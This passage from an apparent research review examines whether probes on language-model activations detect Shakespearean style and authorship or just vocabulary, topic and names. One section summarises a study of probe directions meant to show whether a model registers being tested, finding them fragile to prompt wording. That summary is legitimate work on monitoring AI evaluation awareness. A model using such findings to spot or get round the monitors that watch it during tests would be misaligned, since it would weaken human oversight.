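Suppose that "thou", "hath" and similar words occur in 40% of Shakespearean sentences and in no modern ones. A program that scores a sentence 1 if it contains such a word and 0 if it doesn't would rank those 40% above every modern sentence. The other 60% would tie with the modern sentences, and a tie counts as half. The program's AUC would be:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

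This is well above chance and requires no language model. To reach 0.96 the same way, at least one listed word would have to appear in 92% of Shakespearean sentences. Shakespeare's sentences in the corpus average about 12 words, so if the listed words were scattered at random, they would have to make up about one word in 24 to appear in 40% of sentences, and about one in five to appear in 92%.

A yes-or-no check for "thou" and related words can't explain an AUC of 0.96, but vocabulary as a whole might. A word-count classifier would do much better than such a check because it would learn a weight for each of thousands of words. "Upon" and "shall", for example, are more common in Shakespeare than in modern English, while "okay" and "don't" would count as evidence of modern English. This classifier might score 0.85 or 0.97 on these sentences. Konen and colleagues report no such baseline, so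 we can't tell how much the activations capture beyond vocabulary.

### Controls for vocabulary

In other areas, word-count baselines have given mixed results. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined attempts to read from activations whether a model registers that it is being tested. The usual dataset contains 400 prompts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. A classifier that used only the counts of 725 words separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.993. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions, so words like "choice" identified them, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Word counts also separated harmful from harmless instructions with an AUC of 0.993, and instruction length alone reached 0.799.

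*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 for probes that detect unsafe requests, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text. The probes were trained on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, so vocabulary is less helpful.

Even a probe that outperforms a word-count classifier may be detecting only vocabulary. If "prithee" never occurs in the probe's training sentences, a word-count classifier trained on the same sentences has no weight for it. But the word appeared in old texts in the language model's training data, and the model may have given it a vector similar to those of other archaic words, so the probe may recognise it anyway. A fairer baseline would average the model's starting vectors for the tokens, before any attention. *World Properties without World Models* uses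 starting vectors as a baseline, along with word vectors from simpler models. It also repeats the comparison with each vector reduced to 300 numbers, so that longer vectors have no advantage.

If a probe at layer 18 did no better than a probe on averaged input embeddings, it would probably be reading vocabulary. If it did better, the improvement might come from grammar or phrasing, or from rare words that the tokenizer had split, since the model has to reassemble these in its early layers.

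Another approach is to edit the archaic words out of the sentences and leave the rest alone. Without "hence", Romeo's question becomes "Was that my father that went so fast?", in which only the second "that" is old-fashioned. In other lines, "thou art" could become "you are". If the AUC then fell from 0.96 to 0.60, the probe was relying mostly on those words. The edits must not add a new difference between the Shakespearean sentences and the others, though. If a researcher replaced each archaic word with a blank and retrained the probe, only the Shakespearean sentences would have blanks, and the probe would learn to detect those.

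A researcher could also leave some archaic words out of the training data and test the probe on them. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) ran a similar test on a direction for a property of single words, computing it from 80% of the words, presented in isolation, and testing it on the other 20% in ordinary sentences. In Llama 2 7B, the AUC was 0.91 at layer 2, nearly as high as the 0.94 for unseen words in isolation, so the direction wasn't just a list of memorised words. If a Shakespeare probe trained without "doth" and "prithee" could still detect them, this would similarly suggest that the model groups archaic words together, though that would still be a fact about vocabulary.

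The hardest test uses sentences whose words suggest the wrong style. "I must be cruel only to be kind" is from *Hamlet*, but every word in it is still in daily use. "The word 'thou' fell out of use" contains an archaic word but is modern English. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries with similarly misleading wording to test probes that detect which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary queries, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three of its labels right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a word-count classifier. On the misleading queries, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the classifier's to 39%. The probe's large drop suggests that it relied a good deal on wording, although the misleading queries may also just be harder. But its lead over the classifier widened, so it probably didn't rely on wording alone.

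One can also divide a probe's score among the tokens, without changing any sentences. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for probes that detect which relation a query is about, and checked whether the tokens that raised the score typically occur with that relation. The correlation was only about 0.1, and misleading words could clearly explain only 5 to 8% of the errors. For Romeo's question, the same method would show how much of the Shakespearean score comes from "hence" and how much from the other words.

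### Controls for topic, pairing and the probe itself

A probe can also detect topic instead of style. Řeháček and colleagues worried that their probes would learn that questions about liver metastases are serious and questions about parking are not. For two scales of urgency, they paired most of the serious questions with calmer ones on the same topic and subtracted one embedding from the other. They also kept each topic entirely in either the training data or the test data. Topic then accounted for only 12% and 22% of the variance in the two urgency scores.

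They had no matched pairs for a third scale, which grades how sensitive a question's topic is, and topic accounted for 81% of the variance on that scale. This comparison is a little unfair, because a scale of topic sensitivity should depend on topic. But the probe also measured sensitivity poorly. Changing a question's sensitivity moved the probe's score only 1.9 times as far as paraphrasing the question did, and the researchers concluded that the probe mostly separated clinical questions from administrative ones.

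The paired Shakespeare corpus avoids this problem, but it is still worth splitting by play. For example, SparkNotes may have used different writers for different plays, and a probe could learn the habits of the writers in its training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which probes that grade language learners' essays didn't generalize to other collections of essays.

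Each line and its paraphrase should also go on the same side of the split. If one of Juliet's lines is in the training data and its paraphrase is in the test data, a probe that has memorised the line's content will wrongly classify the paraphrase as Shakespearean. Separating the pairs would therefore tend to lower the AUC, so if Konen and colleagues did this, their 0.96 may be slightly too low. Exact repeats have the opposite effect, because a probe can memorise the label of a stock phrase like "Ay, my lord" in training and apply it to the same phrase in the test data. Keeping the few repeats in Noël's test set together lowered the word-count AUC only from 0.994 to 0.993, but stock phrases may be more common in plays.

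Keeping pairs together also allows a stricter test than the ordinary AUC: counting how often a line scores higher than its own paraphrase. The ordinary AUC compares a random line with the paraphrase of some other line, so differences in content add noise. Comparing a line with its own paraphrase removes most of that noise.

Training a probe on a model with random weights shows how much the language model's training contributes. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a linear probe can often recover the words from its activations. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) recounts that Conneau and colleagues found in 2017 that a probe on a random network of an older type could reach 80.7% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews. The paper's own tests of random networks on a different dataset averaged 57.8% and peaked at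 76%. If a Shakespeare probe did much better on Alpaca-7B than on a copy with random weights, Alpaca's training would have helped, though perhaps only by teaching the model which words are old.

High accuracy can also come from the probe's own ability to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

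A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer had 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could memorise far more, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they can miss properties that a model encodes nonlinearly. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains both kinds of probe on every layer to test whether a property is encoded linearly.

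Linear probes on ELMo were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer. High scores in a model's early layers, like those for sentiment in Alpaca-7B and for academic titles in Llama 2, are therefore weak evidence that the model encodes anything more abstract than words.

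*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task would give it the same label everywhere.

These controls also need some adaptation for whole sentences. If each sentence gets a random label, no probe can predict the labels of new sentences, so the control AUC will be about 0.5 for any probe. A more useful control might be to train a probe to detect sentences containing randomly chosen words, such as "come", "night" and "brother", that are about as common as the archaic ones. If this probe did about as well as the Shakespeare probe, the Shakespeare probe might only be detecting particular words.

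Another option is to shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different points in a model's reasoning. It trains a control probe on labels shuffled among states from the same point, so the control can learn only the effect of position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for another. A researcher could shuffle "Shakespearean" and "modern" among sentences of the same length from the same play, to measure how well a probe can do using length and play alone.

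High selectivity does not show that a probe detects more of Shakespeare's style than his vocabulary. A probe that read only archaic words would be highly selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely encodes the target property, which is too generous in this case.

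Konen and colleagues report no word-count baseline, masking, split by play, random model or control task. They also don't say how they divided the paired lines. Their main safeguard is the paired corpus. Zhang and colleagues matched the inputs but describe no other controls for their probe.

### Would other texts give the same direction?

A probe could pass all of these tests and still depend on the particular texts that define "Shakespearean" and "modern". Noël tested for this kind of dependence in probes of whether a model registers that it is being tested. The study combined identical tasks with six wordings that told the model it was being tested and six that said it was in ordinary use. Taking the difference in average activations between each test wording and each ordinary-use wording gave 36 directions for each of ten small open models.

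Directions from the same pair of wordings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings. The choice of wording also reversed the correlation between model size and score. Across four Qwen2.5 models, it was 0.94 with one wording for ordinary use and −0.82 with another.

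Noël also built meaningless directions by randomly switching which prompt in each pair counted as the test. The published studies had scored each model at the layer where its AUC was furthest from 0.5, and the meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values on the same measure. Choosing the best-scoring layer is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.96 on thousands of held-out sentences, but it could easily explain a small difference between two models or two styles.

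None of these experiments tested style, and a direction for Shakespearean English may well be more stable. Noël used the same wording with every task, so a single task was enough to recover a direction almost exactly. Shakespeare's lines vary much more, but the SparkNotes paraphrases all share writing habits that act like a fixed wording. Both halves of the corpus would contain those habits, so agreement between the halves wouldn't show that the direction represents Shakespearean English.

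Comparing the direction from SparkNotes to Shakespeare with the direction from eNotes to Shakespeare would be a partial check. Both directions end at the same Shakespearean average, so their cosine would be about 0.5 even if the three averages were unrelated vectors of equal length, and it would have to be well above that to be impressive.

A more demanding test would be to train a probe on Shakespeare and SparkNotes, then apply it to the King James Bible and a modern translation. Both the subject and the writers, archaic and modern, would be different, but much of the archaic English would be the same. If the probe still worked, its success would be hard to attribute to the way SparkNotes is written.

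### Diction is part of style

Word choice is part of style under Wegmann and colleagues' definition, so a probe that detects Shakespeare by his diction is arguably still detecting style. The probe would also have trouble relying on topic words like "sword", because the corpus is paired and those words should appear in many of the paraphrases too. The AUC of 0.96 is therefore decent evidence that Alpaca-7B's activations carry information about style, if style includes word choice.

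Detecting Shakespearean English by its vocabulary is still a narrow finding. The model receives the words as input and must retain information about them to predict the next word well, so a probe should be able to detect "hath". A probe that detects only such words would misclassify an office email containing "forsooth" as Shakespearean, and it would not help distinguish authors who differ in sentence structure rather than vocabulary.

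Grammar is hard to separate from vocabulary. "I know not" contains no archaic words, but a classifier that counts single words could use the absence of "do" as a clue, and one that counts pairs of words could learn that "know not" is typical of Shakespeare. A good baseline should therefore include short sequences of words as well as single words. Researchers have also tested novels by shuffling the words in each sentence, and doing the same here would show how much a probe depends on word order.

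Famous lines would be a poor choice for any of these tests. Because Shakespeare's plays are all over the internet, a model may have memorised "I must be cruel only to be kind" along with its source. A probe could then detect that the line comes from *Hamlet* rather than detect its style. New lines written in Shakespeare's manner, or lines by obscure playwrights of his time, would make a better test because they would be much harder to recognise.

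## Do activations tell authors apart by manner or by subject?

Shakespeare's lines have modern paraphrases, but most books have no version that keeps the content and changes the style. Researchers who look for an author's style in activations therefore usually compare different books, which also differ in subject. Probes can tell these books apart quite easily, but most of the evidence about how they do it fits subject roughly as well as style. Better evidence for style comes from experiments that withhold whole books for testing or keep the subject constant, but few of those examine the activations of an ordinary generative model.

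### Telling novels apart in Llama 3.2 1B

Sarfati and colleagues cut novels from Project Gutenberg into consecutive excerpts of equal length, from 8 to 128 tokens. They ran the excerpts through Llama 3.2 1B and saved the last token's vector after every layer. The cuts can fall in the middle of a sentence or even a word. One 16-token excerpt from Eliot's *Silas Marner* is "live in a rollicking fashion, and keep a jolly Christmas, Wh", so the saved vectors are those for the fragment "Wh".

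They mainly compared *Silas Marner* with Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. They trained a linear probe on 70% of the excerpts and tested it on the rest. With long excerpts and deep layers, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. It did much worse with short excerpts or early layers. Three other small models, from Google, Qwen and Hugging Face, showed the same pattern.

The researchers conclude that deep layers encode authorship and early layers don't. This is true of the last token, but the result partly reflects their choice to probe that token. By layer 2, its vector has had only two chances to collect information from the tokens before it. The information is already present in those earlier tokens, and a probe that averaged over all of them might well find it in the first layer.

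Sarfati and colleagues also tested how many directions the probe needs. They ranked the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The probe's accuracy stopped improving once they kept about 16 of the largest of the 2,048 components. Whatever distinguishes the two books is therefore a prominent part of the activations, but a difference in subject could easily be that prominent.

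They then trained a small neural network to sort 128-token excerpts from 13 books, using the vectors from the last layer. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. One book, George Sand's *Jacques*, is in French, and they included it because it would be easy to recognise. Even if the network correctly identified every excerpt from *Jacques*, it averaged about 73% on the twelve English books, still well above guessing.

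The errors are more interesting. The network confused books by the same author much more often than books by different authors:

| Author | Books | Confusion within the author's books | Confusion with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melville | *Moby Dick*, *Pierre* | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Twain | *Life on the Mississippi*, *Roughing It* | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Austen | *Emma*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Sense and Sensibility* | 37.5% | 1.5% |
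| Woolf | *Night and Day*, *The Voyage Out* | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Hawthorne | *The House of the Seven Gables*, *The Scarlet Letter* | 45.6% | 3.3% |

Sarfati and colleagues point out that these books have different topics even when they share an author. They infer that the network relies on an author's habits of vocabulary and syntax, which they call style.

### Shared subjects and shared names

But an author's books often share more than style. Austen's three novels are all about courtship among the English gentry, both of Hawthorne's are about guilt and the Puritan past in Massachusetts, and Woolf's two are early novels about educated young Englishwomen deciding whether to marry. The network often confused novels by the same author in these three cases. It rarely confused Melville's two, which he published only a year apart, but *Moby-Dick* is about a whaling voyage and *Pierre* is a family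 melodrama set on land. We would expect roughly this pattern if the network relied on subject. Five authors are too few to settle the matter, though, and the style of *Pierre* is unusual even for Melville, which could also explain why the network told his novels apart.

The probes could also have used names. Every book in the test was also in the training data, so a probe could learn to associate "Silas" with Eliot and "Clarissa" with Woolf. One of the sample excerpts that Sarfati and colleagues print contains the full name "Silas Marner". Even without names, a passage about a village weaver's loom is easy to distinguish from one about motor cars in 1920s London. Digital editions can also differ in details such as straight or curly quotation marks, and the researchers describe no attempt to standardise them.

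They ran two tests that bear on topic. The first used French novels and their English translations. A probe trained on the French texts to distinguish Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* was right 79% of the time in French and 82% of the time in English. When Zola's *Germinal* replaced one of the two novels, accuracy was only 63 to 65% in either language. The direction from one author's average to the other's was also similar in the two languages, with a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5. For random vectors with this many dimensions, the cosine is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

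This is good evidence that the probe detects something more abstract than French words. But a translator replaces nearly all of an author's words and keeps the plot, the setting and most of the names, so subject is a more natural explanation than style. Some of an author's style, such as the imagery and the amount of dialogue, does survive translation. Comparing two English translations of *Madame Bovary* would be more informative, because the subject would be the same and only the writing would differ.

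For the other test, Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a 19th-century style on the same six themes: guilt, infidelity, sailing, the countryside, marriage and solitude. Linear probes on Llama's activations could tell the two models' writing apart with high accuracy. Theme can't explain this, since it was the same for both models, so the result shows that Llama's activations contain some information about a text's source.

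It doesn't show that the probes used such a signature on the novels. A probe uses whatever separates its training texts best, and Eliot and Woolf differ in many ways that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do not. Two stories about sailing can also have different characters and plots, and the researchers don't mention keeping any story out of the training data. Training the probe on five themes and testing it on the sixth would have been a stronger control.

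*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) comes closer to holding the subject fixed. The researchers collected passages from novels by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. They also had three language models rewrite 96 versions of a story about a Paris bus journey in each author's style. In a two-dimensional map of one text encoder's vectors, the passages from the novels formed three clearly separate groups. The imitations, which all tell the bus story, overlapped heavily but not completely.

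Subject may therefore account for much of the separation between the real novels. But the imitations were also imperfect. A classifier that counted short sequences of characters identified the author of 97% of the real test passages, but assigned only 66% of the imitations to the intended author. A two-dimensional map can also hide differences in the full vectors.

### Novels the classifier has never seen

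A more direct way to rule out names and plots is to test a classifier on a book that was not in its training data. Hicke and Mimno (2025) did this in *Looking for the Inner Music*, using three novels by each of 27 authors. They trained on sentences from two of each author's novels and withheld the third. They used single sentences of 20 to 50 words, removed chapter headings and standardised the punctuation.

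The researchers fine-tuned whole models to write the author's name after each sentence, rather than probing a frozen model. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new task, which changes the model itself. The two largest models, Google's Flan-T5 XL (3 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3 8B, each identified the author of more than half of all the test sentences. They did considerably worse on the withheld novels, but were still right about 6.5 times as often as chance (3.7%).

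The drop suggests that much of what identifies a sentence is particular to the novel, so Sarfati and colleagues' accuracies would probably also fall on withheld books. The remaining accuracy is better evidence of an author's manner, since the names and plots are new, but it could still partly reflect subject. Joseph Conrad wrote about the sea in more than one book, and a classifier that learned from one of them to associate ships with Conrad would do fairly well on another.

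Masking the names in the withheld novels lowered accuracy by an average of 9.28% for Llama and 4.02% for Flan-T5 XL. We can't infer from these small effects how much Sarfati and colleagues' probes relied on names, because names are far more useful when the same characters appear in training.

### Has the model already read the book?

These novels, like Shakespeare's plays, are easy to find online, so a model may recognise a passage from *Oliver Twist* without encoding Dickens's style.

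Hicke and Mimno tested for this by asking the models, before fine-tuning, to name the author of each excerpt. Llama-3 8B was right 33% of the time, while Flan-T5 XL got only one of about 8,000 excerpts right. Llama did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages. It correctly attributed 88% of Dickens's sentences but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling Victorian novelist who is now little read.

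After fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy rose to 62% for Corelli but fell to 44% for Dickens. It had recognised all but one of those correctly attributed Dickens sentences before fine-tuning. Hicke and Mimno suggest that Llama relies on memory for famous authors and on what it learned in fine-tuning for obscure ones, while Flan-T5 learned nearly everything in fine-tuning.

They treat a correct answer from the original model as a sign of memorisation, because they think the model is unlikely to have a stylistic profile of each author. This assumption may be too strong, since I expect a model trained on a lot of Dickens and writing about Dickens to have some profile of his style.

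Names also make it possible to recognise a book without remembering its text. One of the test sentences mentions Mrs Sowerberry, and anyone who knows she is a character in *Oliver Twist* can name Dickens. The 33% therefore probably comes from a mix of remembered sentences, remembered facts about books and some recognition of style.

Sarfati and colleagues think memorisation is an unlikely explanation for their results, because the models couldn't accurately continue passages from the novels. That rules out recitation, but a model may recognise a passage that it can't recite. Larger models can sometimes do both. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports extracting large amounts of text by authors such as Joyce and Fitzgerald. Models from Llama 3 onwards had memorised some books about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers' worst-case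 estimates. Llama 3.2 1B is much smaller than the flagship models in that family and has presumably memorised less.

The probes separated the fiction by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 even though it was new and Llama can't have memorised it. This result is better evidence about memorisation than about topic.

### Does word order matter?

Syntax is a useful marker of an author's style because it depends less on subject than vocabulary does. Sarfati and colleagues tested how much the probe relied on syntax by cutting each excerpt into blocks of tokens and shuffling the blocks. The probe separated Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy when both authors' excerpts were shuffled token by token, 95% with blocks of four tokens and 92% with blocks of 32. If it relied on syntax, shuffling single tokens should have made it much less accurate.

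The probe therefore doesn't need word order, and vocabulary is probably enough. This also makes it less likely that the probe relied on remembered passages, since a thorough shuffle destroys them. But it weakens the case that the probe detects manner, because the words that survive include "loom" and "Clarissa" as well as any words the author favours. Sarfati and colleagues also report, in an earlier version of the paper, that probes could perfectly separate texts shuffled at different scales, so the activations do reflect word order even though a probe can identify the book without it.

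Hicke and Mimno got what looks like the opposite result. Of the changes they made to sentences from the withheld novels, shuffling the words and masking common function words hurt performance most. On shuffled sentences, Flan-T5 XL did worse than a classifier that only counts words. They conclude that the models' representations of style depend heavily on word order.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the two teams trained their classifiers. Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned Flan-T5 on normal sentences and tested it on shuffled ones. Sarfati and colleagues appear to have trained a new probe for each kind of shuffling, so their probes could adapt. A word-count classifier ignores word order, so shuffling removes almost nothing that it uses. It beat Flan-T5 on shuffled sentences, which shows that those sentences still contained information about the author that Flan-T5 did not use.

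The tasks also differed in difficulty. Two novels with different characters and settings are easy to separate by vocabulary, especially with excerpts of up to 128 tokens. Picking one of 27 authors from a single sentence of an unfamiliar novel is much harder, and word order may add information that vocabulary lacks. Fine-tuning also lets a model learn new features that depend on word order, whereas a probe can only use what a frozen model already computes. Shuffling may have hurt Llama-3 8B further by making memorised sentences unrecognisable.

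One could test these explanations by both training and testing Flan-T5 on shuffled sentences, with the same novels withheld. If it recovered most of its accuracy, word order would matter less than Hicke and Mimno's result suggests.

### Function words and the land of Oz

Scholars who study disputed authorship have long relied on function words, because writers use them constantly whatever the subject. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tested how well these words distinguish authors. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on books by one of eight authors, and withheld one book by each author. They measured each model's prediction loss on the withheld books. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means the model predicted the book better.

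Every withheld book had the lowest loss under the model trained on its own author. The researchers repeated the experiment with three reduced versions of the texts:

| What the models could see | Authors with reliably learned patterns |
|---|---|
| Content words, with one placeholder for every function word | 6 of 8 |
| Function words, with one placeholder for every content word | 5 of 8 |
| Only each word's part of speech | 3 of 8 |

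Function words alone were enough to distinguish five of the eight authors, even though the placeholders hid most of the words that reveal a book's subject. The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant. Both did worse than the full text, and grammar without words did worst, which fits the evidence that much of what distinguishes an author is vocabulary.

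However, function words still depend partly on subject. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) notes that Mikros and Argiri tested several supposedly topic-neutral measures of style and found that many correlated with topic. Pronouns, for example, may reflect whom an author writes about more than the author's style. When Hicke and Mimno compared which words drew Flan-T5's attention, "her" and "she" were the most distinctive for female authors, while "we", "us", "our" and "his" were among the most distinctive for male authors.

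The most useful comparison in Stropkay and colleagues' study is between L. Frank Baum, who created Oz, and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued the series after him. Their Oz books share a world and many characters, so subject is a much weaker clue to authorship than usual, but the models distinguished the two authors. The models also correctly attributed a book by each author set outside Oz, and attributed the disputed fifteenth Oz book to Thompson, as scholars now do.

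This is fairly strong evidence that manner alone can distinguish authors, but it comes from prediction loss, not activations. A model trained only on Baum will predict Baum well whether or not it represents his style separately from Oz. The same books would make a good test for a probe on a frozen model, with the probe trained on Oz books by both authors and tested on their other books.

### Training an encoder to recognise authors

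Authorship encoders, unlike models trained to predict text, learn to give similar vectors to texts by the same author and dissimilar ones to texts by different authors. For one text with one partner by the same author, a typical loss is:

loss = −log( e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + Σ e^(s/τ)) )

Here s₁ is the cosine between the text and its partner, and the sum covers the cosines s between the text and texts by other authors. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in cosine matter. Suppose τ is 0.2, the partner has a cosine of 0.8, and two texts by other authors have cosines of 0.6 and 0.2. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If training lowers the 0.6 to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.91 and the loss falls to about 0.1.

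Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho (2023), in *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer*, trained an encoder with a version of this loss on 4.5 million texts by about 70,000 authors, from books, blogs, Twitter and Reddit. Given eight texts per person, the encoder picked the right author from 1,616 new Reddit users 80% of the time, compared with 5% for RoBERTa-large, the encoder they started from.

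The loss depends only on who wrote each text, so anything that stays the same across an author's texts can lower it. If one person always posts about sailing, the encoder can match those posts by topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to prevent this by controlling where the texts by other authors came from. They trained RoBERTa-base on sets of three Reddit comments, two by the same person and one by someone else. The third comment came from anywhere on Reddit, from the same forum, or from the same conversation. Most people in a conversation are discussing the same thing, so topic is much less useful for telling them apart.

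They tested each encoder on all three kinds of comparison. They also tested whether it gave more weight to style or to content. Take the informal sentence "gotta run, dad's waiting". The encoder has to choose which is more similar: "I must leave, as my father is waiting", which has the same content, or "nah, never seen it", which has the same style. The results were:

| Third comment in training | Author test, anywhere | Author test, same forum | Author test, same conversation | Style chosen over content |
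|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorship training | 63% | 58% | 53% | 5% |
| Anywhere | 77% | 65% | 59% | 24% |
| Same forum | 72% | 70% | 68% | 32% |
| Same conversation | 70% | 69% | 68% | 42% |

The encoder trained without any control for topic did best when tested on comments from anywhere, but much of its advantage came from topic. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 59% when the comments came from the same conversation. The accuracy of the encoder trained on conversations hardly changed, so that encoder was probably relying much more on manner.

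The encoder's average score was still below the 50% expected from random choice, so it chose content over style more often than not. Results varied widely by kind of style. The encoder chose style 69% of the time when the texts differed in formality, but only 24% of the time for simple versus complex language and 4% for contractions such as "didn't". As with *STEB*, a well-chosen readout might do better than whole vectors.

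Some of the style features the encoder learned are also rather shallow. When Wegmann and colleagues sorted its vectors into seven clusters, 97% of the comments in one cluster had no final punctuation mark. In another, 90% used curly apostrophes, which were almost absent elsewhere. Curly apostrophes may depend more on a person's phone than on how they write. Controlling for conversation also leaves some clues from content. The researchers point out that two comments in the same conversation probably have different authors if one mentions "my husband" and the other mentions "my wife".

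Wang and colleagues examined a similar kind of encoder by removing either content or style. To remove content, they masked the content words in the training texts, nearly half the tokens. In most cases, the encoders became only slightly worse at finding other texts by the same author. Encoders trained on fan fiction improved when only the names were masked, probably because those trained on the unmasked stories had learned to match authors by their characters. A probe trained on novels could easily learn to do this too.

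To remove style, they had a language model paraphrase the texts they were searching with. They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. If the correct texts come first, fourth and twentieth in three searches, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.43. They compared the authorship encoder with SBERT, an encoder trained to compare meanings:

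| Texts | Authorship encoder, original | Authorship encoder, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |

Paraphrasing removed about 90% of the authorship encoder's score on Reddit and Amazon, but hurt SBERT much less. This suggests that the encoder didn't rely mainly on subject, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. The paraphrases weren't perfectly faithful, but the researchers discarded the worst half, and how well a paraphrase preserved meaning barely correlated with how far the results fell. The score stayed higher on fan fiction, possibly because paraphrases usually keep names.

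Wang and colleagues also found that the authorship encoder was better than SBERT at grouping texts by broad style, such as tweets or Shakespeare, and worse at grouping news articles by topic. They conclude that the encoder mostly captures style but probably retains some content. This is about the strongest evidence available for an encoder trained to recognise authors, but it is weaker evidence about a model like Llama, which had no such training. Finding out which of an encoder's layers produce the effect would require changing its activations directly.

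More recent work has not eliminated the problem. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) argues that a single encoder usually mixes style with content, and trains a separate encoder for each. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) measured how much content contributes to a classifier that attributes scientific abstracts to their authors. The classifier's ceiling accuracy was 53.2%, and its accuracy was still 31.0%, far above chance, when a language model wrote new abstracts with the same content in a neutral style.

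The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping the style instructions and changing the content. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below. Either the classifier can't recognise an author on an unfamiliar topic, or the models that wrote the abstracts couldn't reproduce the author's style on a new topic.

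## Does style or topic account for more of the distance between texts?

In text encoders, topic usually accounts for more of the distance between texts than style does, but this depends on how different the topics and the styles are. There is less evidence about generative models, and the most relevant study covers only answers to the same prompt.

### Readable but small

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether style or topic accounts for more of the distance between texts. In the imaginary crossed collection, Shakespearean style moved the activations by (2, 0), and changing the topic from war to love moved them by (0, 3). A probe could read either property without error. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1 for style and 2.25 for topic, so style accounts for 31% of the total. If changing the topic moved the activations by (0, 30) instead, style would account for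 only 0.4%, and a probe could still read it perfectly.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two unrelated properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of a particular digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits had an odd sum. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new lists, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output. On a plot of the two largest principal components, the lists formed two clusters that depended only on the easy property. Teaching a network the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If style is harder to compute than topic, it might account for less of the variance in a language model's activations for the same reason.

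Probes can identify one property more accurately than another even when it accounts for less of a model's activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each task, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The researchers then predicted the activations from the speaker, the sounds and other features. Leaving out the sounds hurt these predictions more than leaving out the speaker, so the sounds accounted for more of the activations. In BERT, a text encoder, the same method attributed more of the activations to words than to grammar, but grammar still made its own contribution.

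A property can account for a large share of the variance and still have little effect on the model's output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer but contribute almost nothing to its predictions.

### One story in many styles, many stories in one

Icard and colleagues compared style and topic with the help of Queneau and Fénéon, each of whom varies one and keeps the other fixed. They took 73 of Queneau's versions of the bus story and 73 of Fénéon's news items, then used GPT-4o to fill in the two missing combinations. GPT-4o rewrote every version of the bus story in Fénéon's style, and rewrote each news item in the style of a different text by Queneau. This is a crossed design in which each group either varies a property or holds it constant:

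| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One story | Bus story, rewritten by GPT-4o | Queneau's originals |
| Many stories | Fénéon's originals | News items, rewritten by GPT-4o |

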